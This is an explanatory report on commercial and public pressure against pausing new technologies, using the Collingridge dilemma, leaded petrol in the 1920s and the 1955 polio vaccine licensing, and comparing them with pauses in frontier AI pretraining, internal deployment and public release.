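# Why Powerful Technologies Are Hard to Slow Down: Commercial and Public Pressure in Past Releases and in Frontier AI

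## What it means to release a technology before it is understood

Companies and governments have often put a new technology into general use while people were still disputing whether it was safe. In some cases nobody could have foreseen the later harm, but in others someone foresaw or suspected it and spoke up before the release or soon after. Those cases raise the questions of why the release went ahead when people at the time saw a danger, and why, when a warning did bring a halt, the halt was so often short.

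Powerful technologies are hard to slow down partly because of who gains, who loses and when. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson finds a regular pattern: the benefits of innovation tend to be expected, concrete and quick, and particular people can capture them, while the harms tend to be unexpected, slow and spread thinly over everyone. When a release is being decided, its supporters can therefore point to orders and sales forecasts, while its opponents can point only to a worry, which may be overruled even if everyone is honest. Caution should not always prevail, however, because when a good drug waits two years for approval, patients who need it go without it for those years.

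### Six terms

A *precautionary review* is an examination of a technology's dangers that should finish before anyone releases the technology or spreads it further, much as a buyer has a surveyor inspect a house before signing the contract. A *moratorium*, or pause, is an agreed or ordered stop to an activity, for a limited time or until someone meets a condition, as when a town closes its beach to swimmers until the water tests clean. The two often go together because a moratorium gives reviewers time to work. But a regulator can review a product while sales continue, and an industry can pause for six months without learning anything about the dangers.

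The *burden of proof* determines whether a product's maker must show that it is safe or its critics must show that it is harmful. Airport security confiscates an unmarked bottle unless the passenger can show that it is harmless, while a criminal court frees the accused unless the prosecutor can show guilt. The burden matters most when evidence is thin, as it nearly always is for a new technology. In that case, the product stays off the market if the maker has to prove safety, but can be released if critics have to prove harm.

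An *externality* is a harm that a decision causes to people other than those who make it. For example, a bar that makes money by playing music until three in the morning keeps its neighbours awake. *Lock-in* occurs when investment and dependence make a technology costly to change or withdraw, even when a better option exists. For example, a carpenter who owns ten cordless tools of one brand keeps buying that brand's batteries after a rival releases better ones.

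A *race* is a contest in which each developer moves faster than it thinks wise because it expects rivals not to wait. Two newspapers with the same unconfirmed story are in a race when each prints it tonight for fear that the other will. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading AI companies as being in such a race, with all of them going faster than any thinks prudent because each can slow only its own work.

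### The Collingridge dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not yet know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

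Both halves of the dilemma come from the way a technology spreads. Its effects are hard to predict early because, as Parson explains, they depend on which products it ends up in, how many people buy them and how those people rearrange their lives around them, and a prototype can reveal little of that. Control becomes difficult later because the firms, workers and customers who come to depend on the technology have an interest in keeping it and the means to defend that interest. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean up the exhaust.

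Collingridge also tried to explain why some technologies are harder to correct than others. He considered how long people take to discover and correct a mistake, and how much the remedy costs to apply, which he called the *control cost*. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and a need for specialised infrastructure increase both the time and the cost, although the same features can make a technology cheap to run. He also saw that a forecast can help to cause lock-in. Electricity planners who fear a shortage build generously for the demand they expect, customers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises as forecast. The forecast then seems correct, and building more large power stations seems the safe choice.

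The date of a review matters as much as its quality, because a finding is useful only while it is still practical to act on it. Suppose that a product carries a hidden danger, and that reviewers raise no false alarms and become more likely to find the danger with experience. Let *p* be their chance of finding it, *H* the harm that withdrawal would still prevent, and *C* the cost of withdrawal. Withdrawal makes sense only while *H* exceeds *C*, so the review is worth *p* × (*H* − *C*) until then and nothing once *C* is larger.

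| Year of review | Chance of finding the danger (*p*) | Harm still preventable (*H*) | Cost of withdrawal (*C*) | Worth of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 500 | 10 | 147 |
| 4 | 60% | 450 | 100 | 210 |
| 10 | 90% | 300 | 400 | 0 |

The review in year ten is the most thorough, but it comes too late to have any value. The hasty review in year one is valuable, though less so than the one in year four. The window for withdrawing the product narrows further if the maker alone decides and bears only a tenth of the harm. In year four, its share of the harm would be 45 and the cost of withdrawal 100, so it would keep selling. It would withdraw the product in its own interest only in year one, when its share of the harm would be 50 and the cost 10.

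Real decisions are messier, mainly because early reviewers raise false alarms and a rule written in ignorance can outlive its reasons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Speed makes the choice harder. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A technology that spreads in months reaches the table's year-ten stage long before reviewers have ten years of experience with it.

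Parson thinks societies have handled three kinds of risk fairly well, and that this history refutes the starkest reading of the dilemma, in which control is hopeless because people know too little at first and have too little power later. First, some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can deal with the fumes of a new engine without understanding everything else about it. Second, in civil aviation and nuclear power, a few competent organisations build layers of backup into equipment and training, which makes up for what nobody can calculate in advance. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which happened after he wrote, are a hard test of that view. Third, when the danger comes from research itself, public funders can withhold money and a small community of scientists can agree to wait.

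He is less hopeful about dangers that work by a newly discovered mechanism, technologies whose effects depend mainly on how people respond to them, and loosely defined fields, such as artificial intelligence, that group many capabilities under one name. He is also cautious about the cases he counts as successes, because a few decades without a rare catastrophe cannot prove that it was well guarded against, and some decisions to proceed may have been lucky.

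Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed by keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to large ones, and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, even if this meant giving up some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with his recommendations. They also note that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but gave little guidance on how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful interests.

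### Who presses for speed

*Commercial pressure* is the pull towards early release from expected revenue, rivals, investors and money already committed. The committed money is easy to underrate. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the technology news outlet The Information that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. They conclude that capital on this scale will prevent AI companies from slowing down. That conclusion is too strong, since Anthropic postponed a training run later that year, but commitments of this size do make every month of delay expensive.

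*Public pressure* is demand from patients, users, voters or the press, and it can push toward caution or toward adoption. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an American example of each. In 1976 and 1977, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, pressed for more caution than the federal government required of laboratories that worked with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different sources. With the polygraph, the pressure was toward adoption. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, used his machine on a real theft in 1921, and journalists, to his dismay, named it the "lie detector". A judge refused to admit its results at a murder trial in 1922, and scientists repeatedly argued against its use in court, but employers adopted it anyway. By 1983, a research office of the US Congress estimated that Americans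 outside the federal government took more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring, but found only limited evidence that the tests were valid.

The polygraph also shows that commercial and public pressure can be hard to separate. The story sold newspapers, and the employers who wanted the tests were also the customers who bought them. The distinction still matters because the two pressures are relieved in different ways. A company under commercial pressure may wait if its rivals wait too, but an agreement among companies to wait doesn't help a patient who wants a drug now.

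### What a pause at an AI company can stop

A *frontier model* is an AI model that is among the most generally capable of its time. It learns its skills from examples rather than from instructions written by its developers. The model is a network of simple computing units, and software adjusts the strength of the connections between them (the *weights*) when the output is wrong. *Pretraining* is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and add tools, filters and an interface.

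A company's staff may start using a model well before any customer does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making a working AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Safeguards are often lighter for internal use. Companies frequently use internal versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model read private code or launch training runs, which outside customers cannot have it do.

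*Public release* gives people outside the company access to the model. The company can still change the model or switch it off if customers use it through the company's servers, but nobody can recall the weights once the company has published them for anyone to download. How a developer releases a model therefore partly determines how hard the model will be to control later.

A pause can apply to pretraining, internal deployment or public release, and reports do not always distinguish between them. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). The company also announced that it would wait 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help develop its successors, which limits internal deployment. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*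 opened by reporting a postponed release and explained only later in the article that the decision concerned pretraining.

A company that delays pretraining can still sell its existing models, while one that delays a public release can still use the unreleased model internally, perhaps to build the next one. Kwon and Casper place internal deployment upstream of public release for this reason. Outsiders can also check a delayed release far more easily than a delay in internal work, because a product on the market attracts users, researchers and reporters, while outsiders learn about an internal model only what the company chooses to disclose.

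### The cases and the questions

This report examines cases in which someone raised a danger before the release or soon after it, a review or pause was possible, and records show the pressures against it. Six historical cases meet these conditions: leaded petrol, the polio vaccine of 1955, American nuclear power, recombinant DNA, drug approval in the United States and the Boeing 737 MAX. The report then covers two periods of AI deployment, from 2022 to 2025 and in 2026. It includes cases in which caution held or speed saved lives, because selecting only disasters would predetermine the conclusion.

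The same four questions apply to each case.

1. What did people know at the time? Later evidence can show who was right, but it cannot show who was reckless. Even the record of the day needs care, because when someone claims to have found a new kind of harm, honest scientific doubt and the self-interest of the industry tend to arrive together and in the same language.

2. Who wanted speed? The answer may include patients or voters as well as the maker, and it matters what each of them stood to lose by waiting.

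3. Who could say no? Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that in frontier AI they sit in different hands. An adviser who can only warn, or a scientist who can only publish, does not count as someone who could say no.

4. What ended the pause, or prevented one? New evidence of safety is one possibility. A deadline, a lost market or a change of government are others, and they say nothing about the danger. Voluntary moratoria among researchers deserve particular attention here, because Issues in Science and Technology judges that they have rarely, if ever, been enough once a powerful technology has left the laboratory.

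## Leaded petrol in the United States, 1921 to 1926: a sales halt that was reversed

A petrol engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark. Engineers of the early 1920s knew this but could not use it, because ordinary petrol under that pressure burned too fast and made the engine *knock*, a hammering that worried drivers and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, estimated that cars got only about 5 per cent of the energy out of their petrol. He gave that figure in Washington on 20 May 1925, at a meeting recorded in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). By then General Motors had found a cure for knock, sold it for two years and taken it off the market.

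### From the laboratory to the filling station

Kettering's assistant Thomas Midgley had been testing additives since 1916. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) traces the search through General Motors' papers. Iodine stopped the knock but was expensive and corrosive, and aniline smelled so bad that Midgley doubted drivers would stand it. On 9 December 1921 the team tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, and two or three grams in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock in the test engine. Kettering named the product "Ethyl", with no mention of lead.

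Doctors already knew that lead was one of the most common industrial poisons. During 1922 four experts wrote to Midgley in alarm about the new compound, among them Reid Hunt of Harvard and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied exhaust gases. Another of the four, Kraus, a chemist who had worked on the compound for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In November Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the Public Health Service, raised the matter with Pierre du Pont, whose family's chemical company owned a third of General Motors. Midgley replied on 30 December that his company had given the problem serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He had lead poisoning himself that winter. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol on 1 February 1923.

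Formal testing began after the launch. In September 1923 the Bureau of Mines, a federal research agency, agreed to expose animals to the exhaust of an engine that General Motors supplied. Under the contract, the company received every manuscript for "comment, criticism and approval". Bureau staff wrote "Ethyl" instead of "lead" in their letters so that leaked letters would not alarm the newspapers. The Public Health Service had left the work to the bureau because it had no money for its own study.

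### Other cures for knock, and what the patents were worth

Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that Midgley told fellow chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available for the purpose. Midgley already knew of others. In October 1921 he had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, and in June 1922 he and a colleague wrote that benzene and alcohol were well-known remedies. In its sales contracts, General Motors rated three grams of the lead fluid as equal to 40 per cent benzene. Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey, General Motors' partner in the lead business, told the 1925 conference that benzene blends had made up 70 per cent of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923.

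These alternatives had drawbacks. Benzene is also a cumulative poison, and when Howard suggested that it had done no harm in Baltimore, the city's health official replied that nobody had looked. Alcohol was hard to obtain during Prohibition. A General Motors chemist calculated that replacing all petrol with alcohol would take 46 per cent of the country's foodstuffs, although by the same calculation a 20 per cent blend would have needed less than a tenth of them. The claim that lead had no substitute was true only in the sense that no other cheap additive worked in tiny doses.

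Lead was also much easier to control through patents than alcohol or benzene. People had burned alcohol before they burned petrol, and several firms already sold benzene blends, so General Motors could hardly have kept rivals out even with patents on particular mixtures. Years earlier, Howard had advised Standard Oil that a company with exclusive rights to an anti-knock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". In March 1923 Midgley guessed that the lead additive would go into at least 20 per cent of American petrol and bring in three cents a gallon. Americans then bought about eight billion gallons a year, so a 20 per cent share would have brought in about $48 million a year before costs. Kovarik has given figures from $36 million to $60 million for the same forecast, and thinks actual profits far exceeded it within a decade.

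### Deaths at the plants, and the halt

In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director to treat the new factory "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's lead over possible competitors. At least three workers had already died making or bottling the fluid when General Motors and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in August 1924, with Kettering as president. Standard Oil built its own plant at Bayway, New Jersey, in under three months. Workers there opened the reaction vessels by hand and pushed the steaming sludge through a floor grate with shovels and boots. Du Pont engineers who visited in September were shocked, but Standard Oil dismissed their warnings.

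In late October five Bayway workers died, several of them in violent delirium, and more than 30 others went to hospital. Kovarik counts 15 deaths in total, including two at Dayton and eight at Du Pont's plant between 1923 and 1925. That total is the top of the range Henderson gave at the conference.

New Jersey, New York City and Philadelphia stopped sales of leaded petrol. New York State banned only the concentrated fluid, so driving into Manhattan with petrol bought legally in Buffalo could break the law. The Bureau of Mines published the results of its animal tests on 31 October, at General Motors' insistence. It judged the danger from exhaust "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street or garage.

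The Ethyl company suspended sales on 5 May 1925, after motorists had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. Its representative said that the board had acted without any pressure whatsoever. That is hard to accept, because several bans were in force and a federal conference was fifteen days away. But no federal official had ordered the halt, and none could have. Cumming opened the conference by explaining that no federal law gave his service power over such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Henderson remarked that the government would have had that power if petrol were a food.

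### The conference of 20 May 1925

Howard, speaking for Standard Oil, General Motors and Du Pont, argued that modern industry depended on a finite supply of oil. He said ten years of research had given the companies "this apparent gift of God", a few cubic centimetres of fluid that could make a gallon of petrol go 50 per cent further, and that they could not in conscience give it up because some laboratory animals had died and others had not. Some evidence supported him. Health officers in Ohio, where sales began, had checked filling stations in several cities and found no case of poisoning, and a Navy officer described long flights on the fuel without ill effect. Pennsylvania's chief of industrial hygiene added that hundreds of trades used lead, and asked why the country should single out this one.

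Henderson estimated that a man who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead. He based this on measurements of carbon monoxide in New York streets and the amount of lead that should accompany it in exhaust. According to an estimate he cited, one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. His figure assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, and he admitted that any lead that stuck in the silencer would reduce it. But he pointed out that many painters and printers already carried as much lead as their bodies could cope with, so a small addition might make them ill. In a speech a month earlier, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that "the development of lead poisoning will come on so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the government noticed.

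Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial disease, argued that nobody could supervise the use of leaded petrol closely enough across a whole country. Lead accumulates slowly and seldom produces striking symptoms, she said, and even a careful employer with a factory doctor never fully prevents poisoning. She pointed out that British chemists had replaced a solvent used to make aircraft during the First World War after it killed 12 workers, even though the country desperately needed fighter planes. She thought American chemists could find a replacement for lead in petrol too. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau told Howard that leaded petrol, which he had called a gift of God, was not one for the 11 workers it had killed and the 149 it had poisoned by her count.

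The most revealing dispute was about Robert Kehoe's control group. Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who worked with the Ethyl company, had compared men who handled leaded petrol with men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold it. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and concluded that the handlers' results meant little. Joseph Aub of Harvard replied that normal people have no lead in their excreta, and his colleague David Edsall said that Kehoe must have made a technical error or overlooked some exposure. Kehoe's conclusion implied that some lead in the body was natural, but if he had overlooked an exposure, he was using contaminated people as his standard of health.

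Two health officials then proposed a committee of experts, with no retail sales until it reported. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but would "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". The delegates gave way, and their final resolution endorsed the company's decision to stop "temporarily" as wise. It asked the Surgeon General for a report by 1 January if possible, and called for the whole investigation to be publicly funded and for a second public conference to hear the results. The halt therefore remained the company's own decision, and although the report had a target date, there was no agreed test that leaded petrol had to pass before sales resumed.

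### Seven months of study

The committee had seven members, including Edsall and Reid Hunt, who had warned Midgley in 1922. It delivered its report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), on 17 January 1926, about seven months after it began work.

The committee's main evidence was a Public Health Service study of men in garages and filling stations in Cincinnati and Dayton. Doctors tested the men's muscle strength, because advanced lead poisoning can cause paralysis, and looked for a dark line on their gums. They also examined blood under a microscope for *stippling*, small dots that appear in red cells when lead disturbs how the cells form. Some men had stippled cells, and the committee noted that some had stored a little lead, but none had obvious outward signs of poisoning.

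Stippling shows that lead has reached the blood and affected it, though the man may feel perfectly well. Kehoe himself had told the conference that stippling was very good evidence of chronic lead poisoning. The committee could have read the stippled cells as an early stage of harm or as a sign of exposure too slight to matter. Doctors would have had to follow the same men for years to tell which reading was right.

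Leaded petrol had been on general sale for only 27 months before the halt, so no pump attendant had handled it in ordinary trade for longer than that. To use invented figures, suppose a man stores 0.05 milligrams of lead a day and falls ill once he has stored 200 milligrams. After 27 months he carries about 41 milligrams and passes every test of strength and gum colour, just as a man whom the lead will never harm would, but he will fall ill in the eleventh year. The difficulty was real because, as Aub had told the conference, the body stores nearly all its lead in the bones, where an ordinary examination will not find it.

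The samples were also too small to rule out poisoning in a small share of handlers. Burnham complained in May that the industry had reported on only 30 men who handled the fuel. If leaded petrol were poisoning one handler in a hundred, doctors who examined 30 of them would find no cases about three times in four. At that rate, about 7,600 of the roughly 760,000 drivers, garage hands and pump attendants on Burnham's list would be poisoned.

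To assess the risk to the general public, the committee relied partly on an Ethyl laboratory test, which suggested that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. From this, Hunt made what he called a very tentative estimate that street exposure was far below the danger level. Kovarik objects that an engine collects lead mainly while it is new and that the test engine ran for only 1,000 hours. Independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than Hunt had estimated.

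Howell and colleagues concluded that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that the states regulated its sale and use. They acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation must not lapse and asked for public money to continue it.

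The committee's conclusion that there was no proof of harm was a reasonable summary of the evidence. Every serious poisoning it knew of had happened where men made or blended the concentrated fluid, which the company had by then withdrawn from filling stations. About 300 million gallons of leaded petrol had been sold without one confirmed case among motorists, and the best-known substitute was itself a cumulative poison. On that evidence, the committee could not honestly have written that leaded petrol was harming the public.

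It did not follow that sales should resume. Aub had told the conference that the makers should first prove the exhaust harmless, because leaded petrol might scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. By that standard, the same blood slides and caveats would have justified a longer halt. In *Gift of God*, the historians Rosner and Markowitz conclude that officials and scientists came under pressure to protect the growing oil and car industries by playing down the hazard. They may be right, but the deadline and the wording of the question could have led a committee under no pressure to the same answer.

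### Kehoe's rule

Sales resumed, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. The follow-up study never received public funding. The lead industry paid for research instead, mostly through Kehoe, who was at once a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of its Kettering Laboratory and medical director of the Ethyl company.

Kehoe had said at the conference that the company would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard, but that nobody should throw so useful a product "into the discard on the basis of opinions". The offer may have been sincere, but it put the burden of proof on the critics, who had to demonstrate a slow and hidden injury while sales continued and the seller paid for most of the research.

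The research built on the Columbus result. Kehoe held that some lead in the body is natural, that the body excretes it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He tested this on human subjects, who ate or breathed measured doses for months or years, and set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used those figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980. His critics did not deny that the body excretes lead. The weakness in his reasoning was that he treated everyone below the threshold as unharmed, although he had chosen it to mark the point at which a doctor would notice symptoms. Few others could check his work, and a Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual" for one small group to do all the research in a field.

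The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. He found that lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair contaminated his samples. In a 1965 paper, he argued that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for a natural level. Edsall had voiced a similar suspicion about Kehoe's controls forty years earlier. Kehoe reviewed the paper, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later work on polar ice and ocean sediments supported his argument.

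Kehoe's rule lasted in law until 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, and the Ethyl company sued. A panel of judges struck the limit down as arbitrary, but the full appeals court reversed that decision and held that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before it acted. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe how they drafted that first limit and stress how much scientists independent of the industry contributed to it.

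### The phase-out and the harm

Lead disappeared from petrol partly because of better evidence and partly because General Motors came to need unleaded fuel. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust gases, and the company planned to make them with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer earned anything from the additive. American refiners cut the average lead content of petrol from 2.2 grams a gallon in 1973 to 0.1 in 1986, and Congress banned lead in fuel for road vehicles from 1996.

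The World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme have since led the removal of lead from car petrol in every country. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, calls the introduction of leaded petrol a catastrophe for global health. It says the lead lowered intelligence and disordered behaviour in millions of children, and caused early deaths from heart and kidney disease among millions of adults.

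Blood tests give a narrower but more reliable measure. When unleaded pumps began to appear in the mid-1970s, the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average had fallen to 3.6. The fall alone does not prove that petrol was the cause, but other countries recorded similar declines as they removed lead from their petrol. In the early 1990s American health authorities lowered their definition of childhood lead poisoning to 10 micrograms. The average for young children in the mid-1970s was above that level, although it was only about a quarter of Kehoe's threshold for children.

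## The polio vaccine of 1955: a licence granted within hours

Leaded petrol went on sale early because its makers expected to profit from it. The strongest pressure to release the first polio vaccine quickly came from parents who wanted it for their children and from a charity funded by public donations.

Poliovirus spreads through the gut. Most people who catch it never notice, but in a minority it causes muscle weakness, paralysis or death. American epidemics came in summer, and doctors could not prevent or cure the disease. In 1952, the worst year on record, the country reported nearly 58,000 cases, according to The Clinical Times' *Salk Inactivated Polio Vaccine Field Trial*. Bruce Fye, who took part in the vaccine trial as a schoolboy in Ohio and later became a historian of medicine, told the magazine Distillations that he and his parents were "petrified of getting polio". According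 to American Heritage's *Miracle Workers*, a Gallup poll taken during the trial found that more Americans had heard of the trial than knew the president's full name.

### The charity and its trial

Franklin Roosevelt had founded the charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which raised its money through the annual March of Dimes. The foundation backed Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh, who grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde. His rivals were trying to make a vaccine from weakened live virus. According to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists, the main reason for using killed virus was to shorten testing and get a vaccine to the public sooner.

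In 1954 the charity ran one of the largest clinical trials in history. *A calculated risk* (Meldrum, 1998) reports that doctors injected 623,972 schoolchildren with vaccine or a placebo, and that more than a million others served as uninjected controls. In some areas the organisers offered vaccine to second graders and compared them with first and third graders. In others they gave children in all three grades either vaccine or a placebo at random, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which. The second design is more reliable because families who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and a doctor who knows that a child has had the vaccine may hesitate to diagnose polio.

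The trial had to be huge because paralysis was rare. In upstate New York in 1955, about 21 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children aged six to ten developed paralytic polio during the season. A trial with 10,000 such children in each group would have produced, on average, about two cases among the unvaccinated, far too few to show whether a vaccine worked. In the full trial, the vaccine was 80 to 90 per cent effective against paralytic polio.

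The trial provided narrower evidence on safety than its size suggests. Five companies made vaccine for it, but the charity used only vaccine from the two largest, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, to reduce variation. The other three were Wyeth, Pitman-Moore and Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) also describes a later change of recipe. In November 1954 the makers learned that a preservative was weakening some lots, and they threw away several million doses. The government laboratory regarded vaccine without the preservative as technically a different product and asked for more data before licensing it. Salk supplied results from 6,000 children.

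In August 1954, eight months before anyone knew the trial's result, the charity ordered up to 27 million one-cubic-centimetre doses of vaccine so that the makers would stay in production. According to *The great polio vaccine mess and the lessons it holds* (Spector, 2021), the charity had acquired enough for every first and second grader in the country. The order shifted much of the commercial risk from the companies to the charity. It also meant that vaccine was already in storage when the result came, a few months before the polio season.

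### 12 April 1955

Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who had analysed the trial for the charity, announced the result at Ann Arbor on 12 April. The same day, a group of consultants met there with William Workman, head of the Laboratory of Biologics Control, the government laboratory that oversaw vaccines. They reviewed Francis's report and the proposed production rules, and agreed unanimously that the evidence justified a licence. By the usual account, this took about two and a half hours. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare then licensed the five companies from the trial and a sixth, Sharp and Dohme. The laboratory released 13 lots of vaccine that day and the next.

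*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the speed to political pressure. The Public Health Service itself said it had planned to act quickly if the trial succeeded, so that children could have the vaccine that summer. Patients later pressed American drug regulators with much the same argument. The service had also done a good deal of work beforehand. Workman's staff had inspected the factories in the autumn, had been receiving samples and production records since January, and had visited Francis a week before the announcement to see early data. How the laboratory had checked the vaccine and what it had not told the consultants mattered more than how briefly they met.

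### Why the last live virus is hard to kill and hard to find

Formaldehyde stops the virus from multiplying but leaves enough of its outer shape intact for the body to recognise it and make antibodies. Too little treatment leaves some live virus, and too much makes the vaccine ineffective. Salk's method assumed that the number of live particles falls by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. A maker could therefore measure the early fall, use it to predict when no live virus would remain, and continue the treatment well past that point.

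The assumption fails if some particles are harder for the formaldehyde to reach. If a dose starts with ten million live particles and formaldehyde kills nine in ten every 12 hours, about one dose in 100,000 should contain a live particle after six days. But if ten of those ten million sit inside clumps or scraps of cell, where killing nine in ten takes three days, roughly one live particle will remain for every ten doses. The early measurements would be almost identical in both cases.

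Something like this happened in the factories, where the Public Health Service found that makers "not infrequently" detected live virus after the treatment should have finished. Before the trial, the Swedish virologist Sven Gard had presented research that cast doubt on Salk's procedure, but Salk did not adopt the changes Gard proposed. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book by the infectious disease specialist Paul Offit, lists other problems: the makers did not fully understand the process, the tests were insensitive, and one of the three virus strains was extremely virulent. A seemingly trivial switch to glass filters also had enormous consequences, because filtering is supposed to remove the debris that can shelter virus from formaldehyde.

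Tests on the finished vaccine could not make up for this. Testing uses up the doses, so a laboratory can examine only a sample. Suppose a lot of 100,000 doses contains one live particle per 1,000 doses. A laboratory that tests 500 doses has a 39 per cent chance of finding a live particle, even if its method detects every one in the sample. Three laboratories that each test a different 500 doses have a 78 per cent chance between them. A company that makes every lot this badly would get 11 lots in a row past a single laboratory less than once in 200 attempts, so requiring consecutive lots to pass can expose a faulty process that a test of one lot would miss.

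### The tests that lapsed after the trial

The charity had used both these safeguards in 1954. The maker, Salk's laboratory and Workman's laboratory each tested the trial vaccine, and a committee of the charity had to approve it. The charity also required makers to report any difficulty in eliminating live virus and to show that they could produce 11 successive clean lots, according to City Journal's *Why New Vaccines Are Scarce*. Of the first six lots the government laboratory tested, two failed, and two more failed the makers' own tests. The committee delayed the trial by four weeks and approved the vaccine after ten further batches passed and 7,500 children in the Pittsburgh area had received commercially made vaccine without apparent harm.

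The safeguards after licensing were much weaker.

| | Trial vaccine, 1954 | Licensed vaccine, April 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it for live virus | The maker, Salk's laboratory and the government laboratory | The maker; the government laboratory ran tissue culture tests on about half the lots and completed monkey tests on six |
| Evidence of a consistent process | Eleven successive clean lots | No such rule |
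| Failed lots | The maker had to report difficulties | The maker sent records only of lots it wanted to sell |

Under the later rules, a company could discard several lots that contained live virus, submit the next one that passed, and appear to have no problem without falsifying anything. The laboratory normally released vaccines by checking the maker's paperwork, and it treated this one in much the same way, although the process was new and had already failed in 1954.

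Workman's laboratory also had direct evidence about Cutter's vaccine. Bernice Eddy, one of its scientists, tested six samples between August and November 1954, and three of them paralysed monkeys. She reported this to Workman, but he never told the licensing committee, according to The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020), which relies on Offit for that point. The Public Health Service's calendar of events, published the next summer, has entries for those months on plant inspections and the preservative, but none on the monkeys. The committee might have gone ahead anyway, since the six production lots that the laboratory later tested in full all passed. But if it had seen her result, it would almost certainly have asked Cutter how many lots it had thrown away.

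### Recall, suspension and restart

The first report of a paralysed child reached the Public Health Service from Chicago on 25 April, and five more followed from California the next day. All six children had received Cutter vaccine. On 27 April Surgeon General Leonard Scheele asked the company to withdraw it, and Cutter notified its distributors within an hour. Federal officials had no power over leaded petrol in 1925, but they licensed the makers of the polio vaccine and cleared each lot.

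They hesitated longer over the other companies. Eleven advisers concluded on 30 April that vaccination with their vaccines should continue, although the laboratory stopped clearing new lots. A smaller group then saw the makers' full records, including those of failed lots, and on 7 May Scheele recommended suspending vaccination nationwide. Over four million people had already received an injection.

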